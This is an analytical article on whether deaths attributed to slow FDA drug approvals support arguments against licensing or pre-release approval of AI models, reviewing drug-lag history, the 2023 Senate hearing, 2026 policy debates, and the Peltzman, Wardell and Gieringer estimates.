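# Deaths from delayed drug approvals as an argument against precautionary AI rules

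## Drug approval, drug lag and proposals to license AI

Opponents of licensing artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the record of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell. Since the 1970s, some economists and pharmacologists have argued that the FDA's caution kept useful drugs off the American market for years and that patients died waiting for them. Opponents of licensing infer that precautionary AI rules, which restrict developing or releasing a system before anyone has shown that it does harm, would cause deaths in the same way. People who worry about AI catastrophe reply that a bad drug harms a limited number of patients, whereas one AI failure could harm everyone at once. They add that the benefits of a delayed AI model are harder to establish than those of a drug that has been through trials.

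### How the FDA got its veto

Congress gave the agency its power over drugs piecemeal, usually after a scandal. The first federal law, the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, mostly concerned labels, and even its labeling rules were weak. William Wardell and Louis Lasagna recount in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975) that the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the law's ban on misleading statements did not cover claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress then banned claims that were both false and fraudulent. In 1922 the government lost a case over a liniment advertised as a cure for tuberculosis, because its maker believed in the product and so had no intent to defraud.

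In the 1930s a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, including children. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed in 1938. According to a history of the FDA by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, manufacturers then had to apply to the agency with proof that a drug was safe before selling it. The journalist Daniel Henninger points out in *Drug Lag* that the FDA had only sixty days to object. If it did not, the company could sell the drug.

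The 1962 law, known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, was a response to the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. It never reached the American market because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of its safety was too weak and refused to clear it. Congress nonetheless passed the amendment, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also required them to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug, whereas previously they could sell it if the FDA did not object.

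Critics have stressed that the remedy did not match the disaster. Thalidomide was a safety failure, and the existing safety law had kept it from being approved in the United States. Wardell and Lasagna argue that the new requirements would not have prevented a tragedy of that type. This seems right about the requirement to prove efficacy. But the post-1962 system also made companies file with the FDA before giving an experimental drug to people, and Wardell and Lasagna themselves credit that step with largely ending human trials based on scant animal testing.

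### What a company has to do

A company with a new molecule tests it on animals first, then files an Investigational New Drug application, which lets it begin human trials. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, typically in healthy volunteers. Phase II and Phase III trials examine safety and efficacy in people who have the disease. The company submits the results and manufacturing data in a New Drug Application, which the FDA uses to decide whether the company may sell the drug and for which uses. Doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, which is called off-label use. After approval, the agency can order more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

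Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of system approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. The power to refuse approval also gives the regulator control over the testing. The FDA can dictate how companies run their trials because a company that runs them differently risks a refusal. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost comes from the experiments before the agency's decision, and little from the decision itself.

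Deciding how much evidence is enough has always involved some judgment. The 1962 law requires well-controlled "investigations", and the FDA took the plural to mean at least two successful trials. Wardell (1979), in *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, describes a trial in which the drug arabinoside-A cut the death rate from a brain infection from 70 percent to under 30 percent. Fourteen clinics had taken part, but they had followed a common protocol, so it was one study, and a second would have meant giving dying patients a placebo. The FDA made an exception to its two-trial rule. It first proposed to count three investigators within the trial separately, then dropped that condition because the trial had only fifty patients.

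All this takes time. By Wardell's figures, a drug that won approval in 1976 had needed nearly nine years from the first filing, about six of them in clinical testing and two and a half in review. Only one candidate in ten got that far. Government auditors found in 1979 that the average review took thirty-four months, against a legal limit of six. (Reviews have become a good deal faster since.)

### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

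Suppose a company applies to sell Tamorel, a fictional drug for people recovering from a stroke, and 100,000 Americans a year would take it. Tamorel might save 1,000 of them a year, or it might do nothing for strokes and damage the liver, killing 500 a year. The trials so far don't show which is true, and another trial would take two years.

If the FDA approves Tamorel and it turns out to be harmful or useless, that is a wrongful approval, often called a Type I error. If the FDA insists on the extra trial and Tamorel turns out to work, that is a wrongful delay, or Type II error, and 2,000 people have died whom the drug would have saved.

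Let *p* be the chance that Tamorel is harmful. Selling it now, while the extra trial runs, would cause an expected 1,000*p* deaths over the two years. Waiting would lead to an expected 2,000(1 − *p*) deaths. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3, so on these numbers the FDA should wait only if it thinks harm is at least twice as likely as benefit. That result depends heavily on the assumption that two years is long enough to notice the harm and pull the drug. If Tamorel could kill people for ten years before anyone noticed, selling it now would cause an expected 5,000*p* deaths, and the break-even chance would fall to 2/7, or about 29 percent.

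Wrongful drug approvals have varied widely in how long they lasted. The FDA's historical exhibit, *Drug Therapeutics & Regulation in the U.S.*, includes MER/29, a cholesterol drug that the agency approved in April 1960. Reports of cataracts and hair loss accumulated in 1961, the manufacturer withdrew the drug in April 1962, and a whistleblower then showed that the company had falsified laboratory results. Phenformin, a diabetes drug, was approved in 1959 and stayed on sale until 1977, even though the FDA had changed its label by 1964 because of lactic acidosis, a rare reaction that killed about half of those who had it.

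The right balance between the two errors also depends on the disease. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay on the website of the Foundation for Economic Education, Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University and a long-standing critic of the FDA, discusses an attempt by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo to calculate it. They asked how much risk of passing an ineffective drug to accept in a clinical trial, given how many people have the disease and how badly it harms them. The usual limit is 2.5 percent. For pancreatic cancer, which kills almost everyone with an advanced case within five years, they put the best limit at 27.9 percent. For prostate cancer they calculated 1.2 percent, a stricter limit than the usual one.

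### "Drug lag" and the "invisible graveyard"

Drug lag strictly means the time between a drug's availability abroad and its approval in the United States, though people also use the term for any delay that drug regulation causes. Henninger dates the phrase to soon after the 1962 amendments. Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, did the most to document the lag. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), he compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971 and found that nearly four times as many new drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. He used the phrase in the title of his next paper, *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* (1974), and it reached the popular press after his 1975 book with Lasagna. Time's *The Drug Lag* reported the book's findings along with a reply from the FDA commissioner,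 Alexander Schmidt, who conceded the lag existed but denied that American patients had suffered from it.

Some of the gaps were very long. Wardell counted in 1979 that the United States had been the 106th country to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole, and the 39th to approve cephalexin, an antibiotic that an American firm had developed. Wardell and Lasagna judged that the United States had lost more than it gained, though they acknowledged that each country had gained in some ways and lost in others, since Britain had approved a few drugs that it later withdrew or restricted as toxic. Estimating how many people died also requires knowing what each drug did and what patients took in its place.

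"Invisible graveyard" is a much newer phrase, and its origin is less clear. Tabarrok was using it by August 2015, writing that when the FDA fails to approve a good drug, "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard." A newspaper column carried by The Patriot Post (2018) and The Daily Signal spread it further. The graveyard is invisible because nobody can identify the people in it. Reporters can interview the parents of a child killed by a bad drug, but parents whose child dies for want of a drug that the FDA is still reviewing may never learn that the drug exists.

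Critics use this difference to explain the agency's behaviour. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page on a site that Tabarrok runs with the economist Daniel Klein, argues that officials lean towards delay because they are blamed for wrongful approvals but almost never for wrongful delays. It includes an anecdote from Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average was over two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying that a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

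That is one man's recollection, and the victims of delay are not always invisible. In October 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters, chanting "No more deaths!" Henninger credits pressure from AIDS patients with prompting a reassessment of the whole approval system. People with AIDS knew what they had and which drugs they were waiting for, and they were organised. The same is probably not true of most people who are going to have a heart attack.

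### The FDA as a model for AI

The idea of an FDA for software predates ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) starts from the observation that machine-learning systems work out their own methods from data, so even their makers often cannot predict or explain their failures. One of its examples is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities during the match, for reasons IBM's engineers could only guess at.

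Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed a single federal agency that could set standards for performance and design, or require companies to disclose how their systems work. Nobody could sell or distribute certain complex and dangerous algorithms until the agency had approved them. To be approved, an algorithm would have to be safe and effective for its intended use, a test taken almost word for word from drug law. Its maker would also have to take satisfactory steps against harmful misuse.

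The comparison reached a much larger audience on 16 May 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in his opening statement that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He later proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away, as shown in footage broadcast in PBS's *The Future of AI*.

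Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, made the comparison with drugs. In his opening statement, he asked for independent scientists to examine AI systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for details, he called for a safety review like the FDA's "prior to widespread deployment", as Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) reported. He also called for an agency that could recall systems already in use. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, disagreed with both men. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, strictest for the riskiest uses, rather than regulation of the technology itself.

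Several senators, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, liked the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But people have since used "an FDA for AI" to describe quite different schemes, and Carpenter and Ezell complain that the debate has mostly relied on "vague metaphors". There are at least five kinds of rule to distinguish.

A pause temporarily stops developers from training or releasing systems above some level, regardless of test results. A licence is revocable government permission to carry on an activity, such as training frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). Pre-release approval means that a government body must clear each model before the public can use it. Mandatory testing requires a developer to run certain tests but lets the developer decide whether to release the model. Disclosure requires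 a developer to publish information about a model or report it to the government.

The FDA requires drugs to be tested and approved before release, and it also requires a good deal of disclosure. Marcus's proposal was close to this system. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, was very different. It required developers of some powerful models to report certain test results to the government, but it did not require an official to approve those results before release.

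## The argument as critics of AI rules make it

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, responded to Marcus's proposal the same day in *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, calling it "a terrible idea". People at the hearing had suggested two models for an AI agency, the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Bailey thought both had caused deaths by holding back useful technology. He wrote that strict nuclear rules had led to more deaths from pollution and accidents than there might otherwise have been, and that late drug approvals had caused "higher mortality than speedily approving drugs that later need to be withdrawn". He expected a similar AI agency to keep substantial benefits from the public while providing "precious little extra safety".

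### The study behind Bailey's claim

Bailey did not name a study, but the most likely one is *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), by Philipson, Berndt and colleagues. His 2023 sentence makes the same comparison as that paper. He had also cited a 2005 economics paper on the same subject in *Reason* in 2007, according to Science-Based Medicine, a blog that criticises medical quackery.

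In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for reviews, and approvals sped up. Philipson and colleagues estimated that this faster access saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years (a life-year is one more year of life for one person). They also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, puts the low end of the life-years saved at 140,000. Both versions calculated the life-years saved by converting economic gains, not by counting patients who lived longer.

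If this is the study Bailey had in mind, it supports less than he concluded from it. It compares a slower FDA with a faster one, both of which could refuse a drug, so it is better evidence for giving reviewers more money than for having no reviewers.

Bailey had long held his view of the FDA. In an earlier Reason article, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Building a 21st Century FDA* reprints in part, he wrote that delaying access to new drugs kills people. He quoted Sam Kazman, a lawyer at that free-market think tank, who wanted people to ask, whenever the FDA announced a major approval, "how many people died yesterday waiting for the agency to act?" It's a good question, but Kazman could only ask it about drugs that turned out to work. The FDA makes no such announcement when a drug fails its last trial, and before that trial it can't tell whether the drug works.

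### Critics who left the drug deaths out

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two technology-policy analysts, opposed AI licensing for other reasons in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, published soon after the hearing. They argued that knowing how to judge a system for policing is little help in judging one for music, and that an agency with power over AI in every industry would become a miniature version of the whole government. They also feared regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Finally, they worried that many audits would be out of date before anyone finished them, because companies update AI systems weekly or even daily.

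Thierer and Chilson did not count deaths from drug delays. They even listed the FDA among the existing agencies that could deal with AI in their own fields, because it can recall unsafe products. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, another response to Altman's testimony, argued that investors would hesitate to back a company that might not get a licence.

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later wrote *An FDA for AI?* with Ezell, noticed how quickly libertarian writers had opposed an FDA-like regime for AI. Carpenter (2024) suggested that their quick opposition was perhaps the best evidence that people were seriously considering the idea. He cited Bailey's article and Thierer and Chilson's essay and allowed that the critics "may have it right", but he wanted to establish first what such a regime would contain.

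Katherine Mangu-Ward, Reason's editor in chief, also made no use of the drug evidence in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI* (2024), despite the title. She mentioned the FDA only as something that had come up at the hearing. Her main argument was that neither she nor anyone else knew whether AI would bring a four-hour workweek or "turn us all into gray goo", so there was no reason to expect politicians to get the answer right. This is hard to reconcile with the drug argument, because someone who claims that delaying AI would kill more people than it saved has to know a good deal about what AI will do.

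### The drug deaths return in 2026

Critics warned about forgone cures in 2024 during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. Debate over the FDA's record resumed in spring 2026, when the Trump administration began to consider vetting models before release.

Ross Marchand, who runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, responded on 6 May in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). He called FDA officials some of the most risk-averse people on the planet. In support, he quoted a 2007 passage by the economist David Henderson and Henry Miller, the former FDA official from the insulin story, which said that a regulator unfamiliar with a new technology demands unnecessary tests to give himself "cover should anything go wrong".

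Marchand's figures are weaker than his quotation. He pointed out that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, while the number of experimental drugs in testing rose from around 11,000 a year before COVID to more than 14,000 from 2022 onward. But most experimental drugs fail, and many of those that entered trials in 2022 would not have been ready for a decision by 2025. He also repeated a claim by Allysia Finley of the Wall Street Journal that a melanoma treatment the FDA had rejected could save 2,500 lives a year. That number is right only if the treatment works, which is what the FDA has to decide.

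*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* is the fullest version of the argument. It appeared in Neil Chilson's newsletter, Out of Control, after Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared the plan to the approval of "an FDA drug". The essay refers to the 2023 licensing essay as something "we wrote", which suggests that Chilson wrote this one too, possibly with Thierer. Its approach is very different from that of the essay three years earlier. It opens with the sentence "The quest for perfect safety has a high body count" and immediately turns to beta blockers, heart drugs whose late approval, according to unnamed experts, caused thousands of American deaths a year.

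The essay's other examples include the AIDS protest of 1988, the slow authorisation of COVID tests and the FDA's long block on health results from consumer genetic tests. The genetic tests are probably the closest of these to AI, because they supply information and any harm comes from what people do with it. However, the essay has no deaths to count for this example.

The essay then argues that approving a model late could do more harm than delaying a medical treatment. A drug treats particular diseases, whereas a model is a general-purpose tool that can help read scans, find drugs, match patients to clinical trials and do much else, so a late approval "could slow or stop progress across the entire economy". Two further objections don't concern deaths. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance teams that startups can't, and requiring government approval before the release of speech-generating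 tools may violate the First Amendment.

Other critics of the White House plan did not cite drug deaths. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) illustrated delay with aircraft, since federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warned that licensing would protect established companies and prevent the industry from learning by experience.

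By July, the White House had set up a nominally voluntary system of evaluations and had used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable, which led the company to shut the model down for weeks. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written that month for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londoño (2026) complained that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. He still regarded FDA-style approval as deeply flawed and accused the FDA of ordering extra reviews for political reasons. But he thought a formal process of that kind would at least be more predictable, because the FDA has to base its decisions on technical grounds and Congress oversees it.

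Proposals closer to drug approval followed in the autumn. In October, Shibu (2026) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was calling for such a process. On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a proposed law called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed dangerous systems, and it would ban the most dangerous ones.

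The drug argument applies more directly to plans like these than it did to Biden's executive order, which gave no official a veto. Sceptics can also raise other objections. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asked what a ban on AI that improves itself would cover, and whether it would include using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. Lorica also asked who would set the criteria for tests of internal models.

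### The argument in five premises

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. Delays in approving drugs have killed more people than they have saved.
2. Officials delay because the public blames them for the visible victims of a bad drug and not for the people who die waiting for a good one.
3. An agency that could hold back AI models would delay them in the same way.
4. Delaying AI models would cost lives on a similar scale to delaying drugs, or a larger one.
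5. The delay would prevent less harm than it caused.

None of these critics sets it out in this form, and none defends all five.

| Text | Drug delay kills more than it saves | Officials fear visible victims | An AI agency would delay too | Delayed AI would cost lives | Delay would prevent less harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bailey | Asserted | Absent | Asserted | Benefits, but no lives | Asserted, with an appeal to existing law |
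| Thierer and Chilson | Absent | Absent | Argued from the pace of updates | Absent | Absent |
| Mangu-Ward | Absent | Absent | Mentioned in passing | Absent | Absent |
| Marchand | Recent examples, no comparison | Argued | Asserted | Asserted | Assumed |
| *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* | Deaths from delay only | Asserted | Argued | Argued | Assumed |
| Londoño | Absent | Absent | Expects political interference | Absent | Absent |

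To show that drug delay has killed more people than it saved, a critic needs estimates of both numbers. The newsletter essay gives estimates of the deaths from delay but not of the deaths that the FDA's caution prevented. Bailey compares the harm from delay with the harm from drugs that the FDA approved quickly and that later came off the market. His comparison leaves out the harmful drugs that the FDA refused to approve, such as thalidomide in the early 1960s, and caution did the most good in those cases.

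The economist Milton Friedman claimed in a 1999 interview that there was "enormous evidence" that the FDA had caused more deaths by approving drugs late than it had prevented by approving others early. This famous remark also leaves out the lives saved by refusing bad drugs. Reason's *The COVID Reckoning Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026), by Zach Weissmueller, repeats it in arguing for an end to the FDA's veto over drugs. Science-Based Medicine checked the interview and found that Friedman had presented none of the evidence.

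Weissmueller also cites cancer researchers who calculated both the life-years lost to delay and the life-years saved by stricter trial rules. By their estimate, a five-year delay to a lung cancer drug that cured one patient in a hundred would lose 282,000 life-years, and stricter rules would save 16. Science-Based Medicine objects that these figures come from a model, not from a record of real events. That's true, but any estimate of deaths from delay requires a model of what would have happened without it.

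The claim about blame is easier to believe, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* defends it on the same grounds as Tabarrok. But the newsletter essay says no one blames the FDA for the invisible graveyard shortly after describing a counterexample, in which more than 1,000 patients and activists went to the FDA's headquarters to do so.

The victims of a delayed AI model also might not be invisible. A company with a finished model can tell everyone that the government is holding it back, and customers who have already used it will notice when it disappears, as they did with Claude Fable. But nobody could identify the people whose lives might have been saved by a drug that the model would have helped discover, and they might not be born yet.

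Several critics argue that an AI agency would be slow because drugs take so long to reach patients. Bailey says a drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to the patient, "thanks to the FDA". The newsletter essay puts it at 10 to 15 years and contrasts this with AI models, which it says are released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. But these periods include discovering the drug and testing it in people, and much of that work would be necessary even without a regulator. A fairer comparison would estimate how much time the approval requirement adds.

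Nobody in this group estimates how many people would die because a model was delayed. Marchand writes of officials who might refuse AI services "capable of saving countless patients' lives". The newsletter essay lists many uses, but some, such as cutting administrative waste and detecting fraud, would mainly save money. It also says only that a delayed model "could" cost more than a delayed treatment.

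The claim that delay would prevent less harm than it caused has the weakest support. Marchand imagines an agency that blocks a medical service because it might give out bad or harmful information. If that's the worst that can happen, he has a strong case. Bailey relies on Montgomery's point at the hearing that existing law already holds companies responsible for the harm their systems do. A court can make a company pay for bad medical advice or a biased hiring decision, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. The newsletter essay acknowledges "some dangerous uses" only in a parenthesis. Lorica is more open than the others, saying at the start that he thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely. A reader who disagrees with him could accept everything the critics have written about beta blockers and still want an AI agency.

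The drug evidence can't settle that disagreement. It is evidence about how regulators behave, and so about whether an AI agency would be slow, but not about how many lives a new model would save or a dangerous one would take.

### A strong conclusion and a weak one

Critics draw a strong conclusion from the argument, that the government should not require approval before release, and a weaker one, that anyone designing a safety rule should count the people who would die because of the wait. They often draw both in the same text. The newsletter essay rejects the FDA as a model and also says that any safety evaluation must account for delayed benefits, such as faster diagnosis and drugs discovered sooner.

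The weak conclusion follows if delay causes some deaths, even if it prevents more. Critics of drug regulation have drawn it for medicines too. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that an agency can make too few wrongful approvals if avoiding them means many wrongful delays. Someone who supports licensing AI could agree with all of this.

The strong conclusion holds only if every approval system does more harm than good, however short the review. As an invented example, suppose a model would save 12,000 lives a year, and a review would prevent an expected 5,000 deaths by catching dangerous faults. A one-year review would lead to 12,000 deaths through delay, so the government should drop it, but a two-month review would lead to only 2,000 and be well worth having. The break-even point is five months. Evidence that the FDA has been too slow is therefore an argument against slow reviews.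 To rule out fast ones too, a critic has to show either that they are impossible or that they would catch very little.

The strong conclusion is also compatible with a good deal of regulation. An agency without a veto could still require companies to test their models and publish the results. Weissmueller quotes the statistician Aaron Brown, who would like the FDA to work more like this, telling patients the odds and forbidding nothing. The newsletter essay expresses more caution about compulsion and recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for people who defend computer networks.

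Jeffrey Singer, a surgeon at the Cato Institute, thinks no regulator should decide which risks adults may take. Yet in Weissmueller's article he says that the 1938 law, which gave the FDA sixty days to object, worked fairly well. A sixty-day rule for frontier models would still be a precautionary AI rule, and on the invented numbers above it would prevent more deaths than it caused.

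## How deaths from drug delay were estimated

Doctors record the cause of death as heart disease or cancer, never as a late approval, so researchers have had to calculate how many people died waiting for a drug rather than count them. The most influential of these calculations, which the economist Sam Peltzman published in 1973 and 1974, put the costs and benefits of the 1962 amendments in dollars and did not give a number of deaths.

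### Peltzman's missing drugs

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, drugs based on a molecule that no company had sold before. He assumed that companies introduce more of them when they expect people to buy more prescription drugs. He extended the pattern from before 1962 and estimated that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the amendments. They introduced 16, as the economist Casey Mulligan recounts in *Peltzman Revisited* (2021). The number introduced in the United States also fell by 54 percent relative to the number in Britain.

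Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if they were all useless. Peltzman checked this using sales, reasoning that doctors who try a useless drug will stop prescribing it. According to the economist Henry Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, Peltzman concluded from sales patterns and expert ratings that at most about one in ten of the new drugs introduced before 1962 had been ineffective. The expert ratings also suggested that the proportion was much the same afterwards.

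The FDA replied that important drugs were still arriving at the old rate and that most of the missing ones would have added little. But its own lists of important drugs kept changing. One FDA assessment listed 15 important new drugs for 1961, and another, three years later, listed two for the same year. Peltzman's figures also conflicted with the FDA's account, because the average new drug accounted for about a tenth of one percent of all prescriptions both before and after the law.

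Peltzman valued the missing drugs by consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. A patient who would pay $10 for a $4 medicine gains $6 from it, and loses that $6 if the medicine never appears. He estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year from missing drugs and another $50 million because older drugs faced less competition and cost more. They saved less than $100 million by not buying drugs that didn't work. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year, or about 6 percent of drug sales.

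An earlier study by James Jondrow found that the amendments were well worth their cost. He and Peltzman agreed fairly closely about how many ineffective drugs people had been taking. They differed mainly because Jondrow left out the drugs that never reached the market, so Peltzman's conclusion depends heavily on whether the law caused the fall from 41 to 16.

The main reason to doubt that the amendments caused the American decline in new drugs is that new drugs declined abroad too. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, showed that their numbers also fell in England, France and West Germany during the 1960s. He blamed a temporary shortage of scientific ideas, an explanation that Wardell called "preposterous". Dale Gieringer, who was also critical of the FDA, pointed out in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985) that the American decline began some months before the amendments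 took effect. He also thought that companies might have become more careful on their own after thalidomide.

Grabowski replied to Schmidt that European governments had also tightened their rules after thalidomide, so a decline there didn't rule out regulation as a cause. He added that companies everywhere relied on American sales to fund their research, so a stricter FDA could stop a drug from appearing in any country. He and two colleagues compared the number of new drugs per research dollar in the United States and Britain, assuming that a shortage of ideas would hurt both countries equally. From this and other studies, he concluded that regulation was one of the main causes of the decline, but that other factors had contributed.

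Peltzman's result therefore still holds, but the net loss is smaller. If the law caused half of the decline, the loss from missing drugs would be very roughly half as large, and consumers would still have lost more than they gained. If it caused only a quarter, the gains and losses would about cancel out.

Some economists also objected to Peltzman's reading of the sales figures. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that doctors who are unsure about a new drug may prescribe too little of it at first, which would hide the pattern Peltzman was looking for. Gieringer argued that spending on drugs is a poor guide to their benefits, because companies had once made a great deal of money from worthless patent medicines.

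### Comparing the United States with Britain

Wardell and Lasagna used the drugs available to British doctors to estimate how many would have appeared without the 1962 law. Britain was a useful comparison because it reviewed the safety of new drugs but had no formal efficacy requirement until 1971.

The comparison covered 180 drugs in nine areas of medicine, introduced in Britain or the United States between 1962 and 1971. Of these, 82 reached both countries. Britain got 43 of them first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States got 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 arrived in the same year. Of the 98 drugs that had reached only one country by the end of 1971, 77 were in Britain and 21 in the United States.

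In these figures, a major new antibiotic counts the same as a slightly different diuretic. To find out how useful the drugs were, Wardell and Lasagna asked British specialists to imagine practising without them. The doctors considered the last ten patients they had treated with either of two asthma drugs then not on the American market. They predicted that about a third would be no worse off without the drugs, but that 19 percent would have a worse prognosis. Doctors who had chosen to prescribe these drugs probably thought well of them, so the answers may be too favourable.

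The authors found three toxic drugs that Britain later withdrew or restricted, and judged that they had done little damage. Older drugs seemed to be a much bigger danger. In one North American study of more than 6,000 hospital patients, treatment caused 27 deaths, only two of which involved new or recent drugs.

Wardell and Lasagna never estimated a death toll from any of this. They thought researchers had workable, though flawed, ways to estimate the total harm that drugs did in a community, but no comparable way to estimate the total good.

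Later comparisons still put Britain ahead. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* reports that of 204 new drugs introduced in the United States between 1977 and 1987, 114 were already available in Britain, on average more than five years earlier. However, 70 drugs were available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States, a much smaller gap than before.

The same essay shows how critics estimate deaths from a delay. In 1988 the FDA approved misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers, after a review of nine and a half months. Those ulcers were killing 10,000 to 20,000 people a year, and the drug reportedly made them fifteen times rarer. If deaths fell in proportion, misoprostol would have saved about 7,400 to 14,800 of the people who died during the review. But this estimate assumes that everyone at risk would have started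 taking the drug on the day the company applied for approval, and it counts the whole review as delay, including the time that even the quickest possible review would take.

### Gieringer's calculation

Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford University, wanted to compare deaths from drug delay with deaths and injuries from bad drugs. His paper is one of the few that give numbers for both.

He looked at how far the American death rate from each of eleven causes that drugs had helped to reduce fell between 1950 and 1977. Deaths from high blood pressure, for example, fell from 74.8 to 24.0 per 100,000 people, a drop of 50.8. He allowed for improvements already under way before the drugs arrived and asked physicians and pharmacologists how much of the rest was due to drugs. For high blood pressure, he attributed 16 to 33 of the 50.8 to drugs. Across all eleven causes, he estimated that new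 drugs had cut the death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000.

Spread evenly over 27 years, that is about 18.5 to 37.8 per 100,000 people per decade, or 1.85 to 3.78 per year. If every new drug arrives a year late, the death rate in any year is what it should have been a year earlier, so it is too high by 1.85 to 3.78 per 100,000. In a population of about 200 million, that is 3,700 to 7,600 extra deaths a year, or 37,000 to 76,000 a decade.

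The FDA's average review of an important drug took 8 to 19 months, depending on the source. Gieringer scaled his estimate to those times and got 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade. The lower figure leaves out tuberculosis, because the first effective drugs for it came out shortly before 1950.

More than two-thirds of the total comes from high blood pressure and stroke, where the evidence was best. Surveys suggested that drugs had brought 35 to 50 percent of people with high blood pressure under control by 1976. Gieringer calculated that this should have cut stroke deaths by 21 to 30 percent, roughly what the experts had told him. For most of the other diseases he had only mortality statistics and the experts' opinions, and he called the results "best guess" estimates.

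Gieringer also acknowledged a weakness in the method. It assumes that approving a drug a year late postpones all of its benefits by a year, but blood pressure drugs had been available for over a decade before most patients got much use from them. In the early 1960s, only about 12 percent of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control with treatment. That rose to 45 percent or more after a national education campaign in the early 1970s. Approving the first drugs a year sooner would not necessarily have brought the campaign forward. But Gieringer thought the FDA itself might have slowed the drugs' use by approving them only for severe cases for many years.

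Another limitation is that most of the improvement came from drugs that the FDA approved before 1962, when its reviews were still quick. Gieringer measured how fast drugs were reducing the death rate and multiplied that by a length of delay. His range is therefore not a count of people who died because of the FDA.

Some of his choices lowered the total. He left out cancer drugs, drugs that companies abandoned because of the rules, and all suffering from nonfatal illnesses, such as crippling strokes.

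### The drug disasters

To estimate the benefits of caution, Gieringer listed every incident he could find since 1950 in which a newly introduced drug killed or disabled about 100 or more people anywhere in the world.

| Drug | Where and when | Harm | Deaths | Other casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thalidomide | Worldwide, 1960–61 | Birth defects | | Over 10,000 |
| Isoproterenol inhalers | Britain and elsewhere, 1962–69 | Asthma deaths in children | 3,500 | |
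| Clioquinol | Japan, 1956–70 | Nerve damage | 500 | 5,700 |
| DES | United States, 1970 | Cancer in users' daughters | 150 | 400 |
| Practolol | Britain, 1969–75 | Various | | 1,000 |
| Chloramphenicol | United States, around 1950 | Reactions after misprescription | 753 | |
| MER/29 | United States, 1960–62 | Various | | 400–500 |
| Cutter polio vaccine | United States, 1955 | Polio | 11 | 204 |
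| Aminorex | Europe, 1966–68 | High blood pressure in the lungs | Over 30 | Over 300 |
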